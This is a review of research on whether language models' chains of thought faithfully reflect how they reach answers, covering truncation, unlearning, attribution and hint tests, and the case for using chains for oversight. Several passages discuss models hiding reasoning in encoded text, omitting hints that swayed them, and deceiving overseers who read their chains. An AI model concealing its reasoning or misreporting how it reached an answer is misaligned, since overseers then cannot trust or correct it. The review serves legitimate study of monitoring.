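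An updated version of the paper covers recent models. On the competition problems in MATH, nearly 60 percent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6, which has about a trillion parameters, and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. The score does identify text that a model can do without. When they deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super's steps, the model kept most of its accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

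A step can score about 0 even if the model used it, because the question is intact in all four conditions and the model can work out the answer again. Suppose that in the Huhulian item the model normally reads 7.2 percent in the third sentence, but multiplies the percentages again whenever that sentence doesn't fit the question. The probability of option D is then close to 1 in every condition and the step scores about 0, although the model took its answer from that step in the ordinary run. The test would work better if the backup started only when the chain supplied no result, because the model would then follow the false number. But it would miss that backup too if the step had no numbers, because the researchers delete such steps, and the deletion would start the backup.

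A step can also score 0 because the model can't yet answer the question. Garcia's smallest Qwen model was right only 2 percent of the time when stopped after its first step. Altering that step can hardly lower a probability that small, even if everything the model writes later depends on it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and may miss causal pathways, and find that later steps score higher on average.

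One of the paper's examples of a decorative step is Nemotron3-Nano's check of a trigonometric identity. Altering the check changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion, whether or not the earlier steps were intact. With the earlier steps altered, this could mean that the model was still certain of the answer, or that its confidence had fallen and the intact check didn't restore it. The four probabilities would distinguish these cases, but the score keeps only their differences. If $P(0,0)$ is high, something other than the altered text is supporting the answer, which is a sign of a direct route.

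The score seems to reflect something inside the network. Zhao and colleagues took the average difference in activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the model's activity at altered steps it had ignored. At the most effective layer, this made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model give a wrong answer in about half of cases, while a random direction did so in at most 4 percent. Jia and Mu had failed to produce this effect with a different direction in a different model. As in the experiments by Kang and colleagues, the fact that a model ignored an altered step is weak evidence about what it did with the original.

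### Sharing the credit

Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its members. Each member receives the average amount they add, over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. In *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, Gao applied them to the numbers in a chain because a model may read several copies of a number and use the majority value. Changing one copy then has little effect, although the model reads all of them. If the model takes the majority of three copies, each gets a third of the credit.

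Gao replaced numbers with underscores in every combination and measured how the probability of each later number changed. In one sample chain, credit for these changes was spread more widely across the earlier numbers in more capable models. The spread was equivalent to an even split among about three numbers for GPT-4 and about two for text-davinci-001, an early GPT-3 model. A single chain can't establish a trend, but the result fits the idea that capable models draw on more redundant sources.

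To apply the method to whole routes, let $T$ be the text route and $D$ the direct route, and let $v$ be 1 if the model gives its original answer with only the listed routes working, and 0 otherwise. If either route is enough, the credit for the text route is

$$\phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(T) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(T, D) - v(D)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

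The direct route also gets one half. Removing either route alone changes nothing, so a researcher who removed them one at a time would give both zero credit. Shapley values also distinguish these cases from one where the chain has no influence. In that case, $v(T)$ is 0, so the direct route gets all the credit.

However, Suzy and Billy also get one half each, because the bottle breaks if either of them throws. The lightning and the match in Halpern's forest fire get one half each too. The calculation uses only the outcome of each combination, and those outcomes are the same for preemption and overdetermination. Another formula for dividing the credit would not help, because it would use the same outcomes. Gao warns that the values may not match how information actually flows in the model.

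The method also requires a lot of computation, because a chain of 20 sentences has more than a million combinations of sentences to keep or remove. *SalaMAnder* (2025) reduces the computation by treating only mathematical expressions as units and sampling the combinations.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use a cheaper method called AttriCoT. It removes sentences from the question as well as from the chain, so it can reach the direct route, which the True-Thinking Score leaves alone. It then fits a model in which each sentence adds a fixed amount to the log-probability of a later piece of text:

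$$\log P(\text{text}) \approx \gamma + \sum_i \beta_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $\beta_i$ is that sentence's importance, and $\gamma$ is a constant.

The basic version removes one sentence at a time. If a sentence in the question and a sentence in the chain can each replace the other, both get an importance of zero. A second version also removes pairs. Suppose removing either sentence alone has no effect, but removing both lowers the log-probability by 4. When fitted to all four combinations, the model gives each sentence an importance of 2, the same even split as before.

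The fit can give this result only if the sample includes the right pair. The second version draws as many random pairs as there are sentences, so the chance of including any particular pair is about one in ten with 20 sentences and one in fifty with 100. Removing one pair may not be enough either. The Huhulian chain restates the question in its first two sentences, so a researcher would have to remove the original numbers, the restated numbers and the result to disable both routes. Wei and colleagues mention that other models could replace the additive one. A model with a term for each combination could represent a backup, but it would need far more runs.

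### Erasing the knowledge behind a step

Bentham and colleagues suggested altering the parameters that store a chain's content. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, do this with unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. For each step in a chain, they train a copy of the model to make the step's content words less likely, while keeping its predictions on steps from other questions roughly the same. They then ask the copy to answer the question without a chain. If unlearning any one of the steps changes the answer, they count the chain as faithful.

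Tutek and colleagues tested four models with up to 8 billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning changed the answer in 22 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the model and question set, while inserting mistakes into the same chains changed it in 16 to 66 percent. Unlearning had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. They conclude that tests that edit the chain's text may underestimate faithfulness, since deleting a fact from the chain doesn't delete it from the model.

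This test removes the text route by asking for an answer without a chain, then uses unlearning to damage the direct route, which is the backup. A changed answer shows that the direct route relied on knowledge that the chain also states, but it doesn't show what the model did when the chain was in its context.

Tutek and colleagues try to address this problem by using only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a chain of thought. They hypothesize that its internal reasoning is then the same in both cases. But a model with a backup route also gives the same answer in both cases, so this rule selects exactly the questions on which a backup could be present.

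One question used in this work is which object refracts light, and the right answer is eyeglasses. The model's chain includes the statement that to refract means to bend light. Suppose the model ordinarily chooses eyeglasses because of this statement, but could also have used the same fact from memory. Unlearning the fact would change the answer the model gives without a chain, so the chain would count as faithful under the test. The result would be the same if the model had answered from memory without using the chain.

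Tutek and colleagues list three possible explanations for an unchanged answer: the unlearning failed, the model had more than one valid line of reasoning, or the chain was unfaithful. They therefore treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness.

The figures are a valid lower bound only if the unlearning changed nothing else. In *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) checked this by making the model unlearn an irrelevant sentence or a scrambled version of the original step.

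| What LLaMA-3 8B unlearned | Answers changed (%) |
| --- | --- |
| The original step | 36.3 |
| An irrelevant sentence | 22.1 |
| The step with its words shuffled | 24.7 |

More than half of the changes could therefore be a side effect of the training. The scoring rule makes such accidental changes more likely, because one changed answer in any round is enough. The researchers unlearn each step in five rounds, so a chain of five steps gives the model 25 chances to change its answer. As expected, longer chains had higher rates of changed answers in all three conditions.

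In a 70-billion-parameter model, unlearning the original step had much less of an advantage over the two controls. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to the same answer, which would be another backup inside the direct route. But they trained the larger model with settings chosen for the 8-billion-parameter one, so the unlearning may have worked less well. They leave the hypothesis for later work.

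The unlearning test would be more useful here if researchers also gave the altered model its original chain. If the model then gave its original answer, they would know that the text was enough to produce it without the erased knowledge.

### Training on the tests

Some researchers use these tests to train models as well as assess them. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a second reward for correct solutions whose answers depended more on the chain, and compared several ways of measuring that dependence. They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, on two kinds of puzzle.

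Rewards based on truncation made the chains much shorter. The chains averaged 350 tokens when one truncation measure supplied the reward and 316 with another, compared with 1,890 under the outcome reward alone. The models derived the final answer in only 27 percent of chains under the first measure and 30 percent under the second. Yu and colleagues explain that a model can score well by leaving out useful information. Its answer is then closer to a guess, which is likely to change when researchers cut the chain.

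A reward based on inserted mistakes damaged the reasoning in another way. The share of chains with words such as "wait" or "actually", which the researchers took as signs of self-correction, fell from 18 to 12 percent. On a number puzzle, the share of steps in which the model tried out a calculation fell from 80 to 31 percent. This makes sense if recoveries are a kind of backup, because a model that checks its work can repair an inserted mistake, and this reward penalises it for doing so.

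To avoid these effects, Yu and colleagues leave every step in the chain and only change the order. They compare how probable the original answer is after the original chain and after scrambled ones:

$$F = \ell(s) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(\tilde{s}_j),$$

where $s$ is the original chain, $\tilde{s}_j$ is a scrambled version, $M$ is the number of scrambled versions (two, in their experiments), and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the original answer, given the question and that chain. A higher score means that the order mattered more.

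| Reward | Accuracy on new kinds of puzzle (%) | Chains that admitted using a hint (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 37.0 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 41.8 | 18.8 |
| Outcome and truncation (350 tokens) | 34.2 | 4.8 |
| Outcome and truncation (316 tokens) | 34.2 | 10.7 |
| Outcome and inserted mistakes | 43.0 | 16.1 |
| Outcome and scrambled chains | 46.8 | 34.0 |

The last column covers only cases in which a hint had changed the model's answer. Scrambling gave the best results in both columns, and the chains stayed long, at 1,762 tokens. But hints changed that model's answers more often than those of any other model, and it declined unanswerable questions less often than the original model did.

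Scrambling clearly does better than the alternatives as a training method, but it is a weaker test for a backup route than truncation. If we scramble the four sentences of the Huhulian chain, one of them still gives 7.2 percent and another still names option D. The model can read its answer from the text in any order, so the score could be close to zero even if the text produced the answer. The question is also still there, so the direct route could keep the score low.

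Yu and colleagues calculate the score with a frozen copy of the original model, to avoid bringing in information from outside. The score therefore measures how that copy responds to the text, which may differ from how the newly trained model used it.

### Scoring the tests themselves

We could judge these methods more easily if we had chains whose faithfulness we already knew. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such cases by giving models false beliefs. One version of a model believes that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and another believes that she is a lawyer. Both should say no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second.

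A good measure should give the faithful explanation in each pair the higher score. Causal Diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does, counting ties as half, so a measure that scores explanations at random gets 0.5. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The yes-or-no versions record only whether the answer changed, while the graded versions record how far the answer's score fell.

| Measure | Fact-checking | Counting objects | Several steps of reasoning |
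| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truncation, yes or no | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.488 |
| Truncation, graded | 0.756 | 0.566 | 0.468 |
| Inserted mistake, yes or no | 0.493 | 0.517 | 0.485 |
| Inserted mistake, graded | 0.534 | 0.614 | 0.542 |
| Chain replaced by dots, yes or no | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.495 |
| Chain replaced by dots, graded | 0.828 | 0.630 | 0.682 |

The yes-or-no versions, which are closest to a match rate, did no better than chance. Graded truncation worked well on fact-checking but not on questions that needed several steps, and the same was true of Gemma-2-9B. For that model, the graded mistake test fell below 0.5 on both of these tasks. Replacing the chain with dots gave the most reliable measure overall. (A fourth task, on analogies, is missing from the table because the false beliefs often failed to take hold there.)

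A direct route may explain why the yes-or-no versions fail. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava planted each false belief by stating it in the prompt. A model given a prompt that says Rihanna is a researcher can answer no without any explanation, so removing the explanation rarely changes its answer. The graded versions can still detect that the explanation added some support. This further supports comparing probabilities instead of counting matches.

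But a high score doesn't show that a measure works when a model has a backup route. Zaman and Srivastava wrote the explanations themselves, with help from another language model for the hardest task, so that the explanations would match the planted beliefs. They counted an explanation as faithful if it stated what the model believed, whether or not the model used the text to reach its answer. To test for that, we would need to know how the models reached their answers as well as what they believed.

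### Removing each route, both and neither

AttriCoT and the unlearning test each contain part of a better design. A researcher could use a factorial design, which would test the same question under four conditions: both routes working, only the text route removed, only the direct route removed, and both removed.

The table shows invented results for the Huhulian item. Each number is option D's lead in log-probability over the next option. A lead of 4 makes D about 55 times as likely as the next option, and a lead of 0 makes them equally likely.

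| Arrangement | Both routes work | Text route removed | Direct route removed | Both removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain has no influence | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Text route with idle backup | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Both routes operate | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Truncation leaves D in front in every row, while removing the direct route singles out the chain with no influence. The other two arrangements differ in the size of the lead when nothing is removed. We can express this difference as an interaction, where $L$ is the lead with the listed routes working:

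$$I = L(T, D) - L(D) - L(T) + L(\varnothing)$$

With an idle backup, $I = 4 - 4 - 4 + 0 = -4$, and $I$ is 0 in the other two rows. AttriCoT's additive model has no interaction term, so it can't represent an idle backup correctly even with data from all four conditions.

Measuring the lead in all four conditions still doesn't show which route was the backup, because an active direct route with an idle chain would give the same four leads. Two active routes could also give the same four leads if either one alone were enough to raise the lead to its maximum, as with Mueller's two neurons.

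Halpern's definition suggests a fifth condition, in which the researcher removes the text route and holds the direct route's contribution at its level in the unaltered run. D's lead would fall to 0 if the direct route had been idle in that run, and most or all of the lead would remain if it had been active. Kang and colleagues did something similar for a single number in a sum by freezing a model's attention.

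The main practical obstacle is removing the direct route without damaging the text route. Deleting the question isn't enough for the Huhulian item, because the chain's first two sentences repeat both percentages. Deleting those sentences too would remove part of the chain. An attention mask that hides the question keeps the chain whole, but part of the direct route may survive in the activity at the chain's tokens. Unlearning avoids both problems, but the control experiments showed that it can change answers for unrelated reasons.

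For comparison, Yu and colleagues tested a reward that covers two of the four conditions. It compares the answers a separate model gives from the chain alone with those it gives from the chain and the question. These answers show whether the chain contains enough information, but not whether the model that wrote it would use that information.

The condition with both routes removed also needs a control, because the answer would change if the intervention had broken the model. An intervention of the same size on something irrelevant, like the irrelevant sentences Mitsuhashi and colleagues used, would help distinguish a broken model from the effect of removing both routes. If the two routes share their last stage, a researcher would also have to intervene before they meet.

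The fifth condition is even harder to meet, because it requires knowing where in the network the direct route contributes to the answer. Kang and colleagues could freeze attention at the right place because their chains followed a template and they knew which number led to which sum. Nobody knows the corresponding dependencies in a reasoning model's chain of several thousand tokens.

A sensible first step would be to try the design on small models built to have a known arrangement. A researcher could guarantee that the chain has no influence by blocking the answer tokens from attending to it throughout training. To build a model with only a text route, a researcher could have a separate copy read the chain and give the answer without receiving the question. An idle backup is harder to build. Training a model to answer both with and without a chain should give it two routes, but it wouldn't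 determine which one the model uses when both are available.

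## Must an answer depend on the chain for the chain to be faithful?

Truncation, corruption and most of the newer tests measure whether an answer depends on the chain. But a chain is faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its answer, and it isn't obvious that the answer must depend on the chain for the chain to be accurate. The blogger nostalgebraist argued in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) that it doesn't have to.

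We can't check a chain against the way a model actually reached its conclusion because, as nostalgebraist points out, nobody knows how the model reached it. Researchers therefore run an easier test of whether the model uses any information besides the chain when it answers. If it uses none, the answer depends only on the chain's text. But nostalgebraist argues that this property is neither necessary nor sufficient for the chain to be accurate.

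A chain can be faithful even if the answer doesn't depend on it, because both may come from the same computation. Suppose that in the Huhulian item, the network multiplies 0.24 by 0.3 in its first forward pass, and the result leads it both to write out the multiplication and to choose option D. The chain then accurately describes the calculation, although the answer did not come from the text.

Dependence on the chain isn't sufficient for faithfulness, because text can carry a hidden message. A chain might contain an open argument that the answer is A because of B, while its wording also encodes an argument that the answer is A because of C. The answer would depend entirely on the text, but a reader would learn the wrong reason for it. Nostalgebraist expects this mainly where training gives a model a strong incentive to conceal its reasoning.

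The post goes too far when it says researchers use "faithfulness" to mean that the answer is a function of the chain alone. Lanham and colleagues define faithful reasoning as an accurate representation of the process behind the answer. They present each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and say that none is conclusive evidence of faithfulness. The objection therefore applies less to their definition than to the conclusions people draw from the tests.

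### Speaking Italian in Paris

In nostalgebraist's thought experiment, a machine has just made you say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and you now have to name the language of Paris yourself. Answering "Italian" would be consistent but knowingly false, while "French" would be true but contradict what your own voice has just said. Nostalgebraist doubts that there is a right choice, but in a corruption test "French" would count as a sign that you had reasons you left out of your explanation. You would also never have mentioned Italian without the machine, so your reaction is weak evidence of how you normally answer questions.

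The analogy fits questions that the model can already answer, but not the problems in Gao's experiment that GPT-4 could not solve in one forward pass. On those problems, the model had no ready answer to report honestly, yet it still recovered from most errors. The analogy also doesn't cover truncation, which removes true sentences without adding false ones.

Nostalgebraist also compares chains with the tools researchers use to interpret a network's internal activity. A hypothetical tool could replace one part of a network with a plain-English description of what that part does, without hurting performance. If a researcher rewrote the description so that it gave "Golden" as the next word, the network might still produce its usual word because a later part compensated for the change. Interpretability researchers find such self-repair annoying, but they don't conclude that their descriptions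 of the network are worthless, and nostalgebraist asks that chains be judged the same way.

The comparison is a persuasive argument that a chain isn't false just because the model ignores an edit to it, but it gives no positive reason to believe the chain. For that, nostalgebraist argues separately that any calculation with too many sequential steps for one forward pass has to go through the written tokens. This is a good reason to take chains seriously on long problems, but it gives little support on easy questions, where answers most often stay the same after truncation.

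### The case for dependence

Lanham and colleagues tested whether the answer depends on the chain because, they write, post hoc reasoning doesn't change the answer, so there is "no strong reason to believe" that it would be faithful.

Rewarding right answers in training discourages errors in the chain only if the answer depends on the chain, because otherwise an error doesn't tend to make the answer wrong. A backup computation weakens this pressure even when the model normally uses the chain to produce the answer. Suppose the model usually takes the figure 7.2 percent from its chain, but would correct the figure without saying so if it had written 6. Training on answers would then do little to stop it writing 6. The pressure is limited in any case, because it favours text that leads to right answers, and such text need not describe what the network did.

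Dependence also matters for oversight. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a 2023 post announcing research results, says that supervising a model by reading its reasoning is "doomed" if the reasoning is unfaithful. It more cautiously calls an unchanged answer a "possible sign" of unfaithfulness.

They had suggested using smaller models where faithfulness matters, and a commenter objected that the largest models are the ones most likely to deceive us dangerously. Tamera Lanham (commenting as tamera) replied that we shouldn't trust chains blindly, but should measure faithfulness on each task and not rely on chains for oversight where it is low. Lanham added that deception may take more reasoning steps than the task itself and so be more likely to appear in the chain, provided that chains are at least as faithful on harder tasks.

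Sam Bowman, another of the paper's researchers, agreed with Lanham but doubted that the results clearly showed faithfulness falling with model size. He thought they showed only "less affirmative evidence for faithfulness", partly because of how the measure works. He said that the larger models' chains were "pretty clearly post hoc in at least some sense", but that the experiments gave no evidence that a chain misled readers about what the model would do in other circumstances. Each question had only one correct answer, so a measure that requires mistakes as proof of faithfulness would work poorly on capable models. Bowman preferred tests that change the question, for example by adding a misleading hint.

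Lanham's proposal holds up fairly well against the backup objection. An overseer who reads chains to catch bad behaviour needs to know whether the model could produce the same output without writing down its reasoning. Removing the chain tests this quite directly, whether or not the model normally relies on the chain. A high match rate on grade-school science questions is therefore a reasonable basis for not relying on chains to oversee that task, but it doesn't show that any particular chain is false.

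### Four criteria for a faithful chain

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define faithfulness so that the answer must depend on the chain. They worry that researchers already rely on chains as explanations. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and 21.7 percent based a method or a safety argument on the chain as an account of the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did.

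They set four criteria:

- Causal relevance: a step fails if we can replace it with its negation and still get the same answer.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion must come from the stated reasoning, and not from something else such as an ulterior motive.
- Completeness: the chain must disclose every critical causal factor, though not every internal operation.
- Soundness: the reasoning must follow appropriate standards, such as those of logic.

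They call these jointly necessary, but also say soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The 2025 version of the paper required a faithful chain to be procedurally correct as well as accurate. The new version defines a faithful chain as one that identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. That is an improvement, because an accurate account of bad reasoning has to include the bad reasoning.

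The criterion of causal relevance is less convincing when the model has a backup route to the answer. Barez and colleagues recognise that models have such redundant routes. A model asked for the square root of 144 might recall that 12 × 12 = 144, apply an algorithm and match the question to similar problems, all at once. They say this redundancy is why deleting a step often changes nothing, yet they conclude that such steps are not causally relevant. By the same standard, Suzy's throw would be irrelevant to the broken bottle, because the bottle would have broken without it.

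They also propose a looser standard, under which each written step must correspond to internal activity that measurably affects later steps and the answer. They would test this by disabling that activity and measuring the effect, which a complete backup could again hide. They do acknowledge that an edited chain may be unlike anything the model would write, so a changed answer might reflect the strangeness of the text rather than the importance of the step. They describe separating these explanations as an open challenge.

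Nostalgebraist asks why we should expect a model's explanation to include every influence on its decision when human explanations don't. Barez and colleagues give three reasons to hold models to a higher standard. In critical fields, we can check what people say against documents and other direct evidence. Training can teach a model to keep its objectives out of its chain. We may freely inspect a model's internal activity, while law and morality limit how far we may inspect a person's thoughts. These are good reasons to require that a chain be accurate, but not that the answer depend on it.

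### Unfaithful or incomplete

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a 2026 conference paper, Zaman and Srivastava reply to the evidence from hints. In a hint test, researchers add a suggested answer to the prompt, select the runs in which the model switches to it, and check whether the chain mentions the hint. At least 80 percent of the chains from three small Llama and Gemma models failed this test in every setting. A backup gives no reason to doubt that the hint influenced these answers, because the model answered differently without the hint.

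But leaving out a cause isn't the same as stating a false one. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain compresses a computation spread across the whole network into a few sentences, so a chain without the hint may be incomplete and not unfaithful. They reason that if the model is only being selective, some of its other chains for the same question should mention the hint. They sampled 128 runs per question and calculated

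$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs that switched to the hinted answer and $c$ is the number of those that mentioned the hint. The result is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs mentions it. When the hint came from a professor, this reached almost 0.9 for Gemma at $k = 16$, while the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in metadata or took the form of black squares beside an option, it hardly rose for any of the three models.

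The high figure is less impressive than it looks because one mention in 16 runs is enough. If each run had only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 independent runs would mention it 89 percent of the time, but someone who read a single chain would usually learn nothing about it. The language model used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and a single false report among the 16 runs counts as a success. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the contrast between types of hint is evidence against lucky sampling, but a near-zero chance of a mention in each run would also produce a nearly flat curve.

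Their estimates of how much of a hint's influence passes through the chain are stronger evidence. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given a prompt $x$ and a chain $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the prompt with the hint and the chain the model writes after reading it. They measured

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c).$$

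The professor's hint had an indirect effect above zero for all three small models, as it did for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B, even though the chains didn't mention the hint. A chain can therefore pass on the influence of something it doesn't mention, perhaps partly by making the other options less likely.

We measure the direct and indirect effects by changing one thing at a time, so we can't use them to determine which route produced the answer in the hinted run. Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.1 with neither the hint nor its chain, and 0.9 with either or both. The direct, indirect and total effects are then all 0.8. Either route was enough to raise the probability to 0.9, but one of them may have contributed nothing in the hinted run.

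Zaman and Srivastava raise a related limitation, which is that the model may use several routes to its answer, only one of which involves the hint, and describe one that doesn't. They say that distinguishing this from a chain that merely leaves out details would require controlled cases where researchers know which routes are active.

### Production, description and prediction

These disputes mix three questions about a chain: whether it produced the answer, whether it describes what produced the answer, and whether it predicts what the model would do in other cases. The Huhulian item shows how the answers to these questions can differ. The table gives four ways in which a model might write the multiplication and choose D. The last column changes the share of television owners who have at least four from 24 percent to 52 percent, so the reasoning in the chain would give 15.6 percent, option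 E. In the last two rows, the model has memorized D from its training data and would choose it whatever the figures were.

| How the model reached D | Chain produced the answer? | Chain describes what produced it? | Chain predicts the answer with 52 percent? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplied while writing, then read 7.2 percent in the chain, with internal multiplication as an idle backup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
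| Multiplied internally, wrote a transcript, and answered from the internal result | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remembered D, wrote a multiplication to fit, and answered from memory | No | No | No |
| Remembered D, wrote a multiplication to fit, and read D in the chain | Yes | No | No |

If a researcher removed the chain, the model would choose D in all four cases. So a backup doesn't change whether the chain produced the answer in the ordinary run, but it makes the unchanged answer poor evidence about whether it did.

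Leaving out an unused backup doesn't make a description false either. We can explain how the bottle broke without mentioning Billy, and the chain in the first row can omit an internal multiplication that played no part in the answer. If that multiplication had also contributed to the choice of D, the chain would have been incomplete.

Descriptions can also be wrong without any backup. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up an approximate sum for numbers near 36 and 59. When researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues class this as a failure of completeness, but the description was false if the network never carried a digit.

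If we want to use the chain to predict the model's answers in other cases, it matters which cases we mean. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tells a model, in one of its prompts, that a simulator will use what the model writes to predict its answer to a similar question. The new question might add or remove evidence, change what the user says about the problem, or contain different hints. An unused backup computation doesn't affect these predictions as long as the model can still write a chain and take its answer from it. In the first row, the model would write 15.6 percent and choose E.

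The prediction fails when someone interferes with the chain. If we knew only what the model in the first row had written, we would expect it to fail without the third sentence, but the backup gives D again. Barez and colleagues say that a complete chain lets us understand or predict the model's behaviour, but when there is an idle backup, a complete chain may not be enough. It may disclose everything that produced this answer and still not show that the model could have reached it without writing anything.
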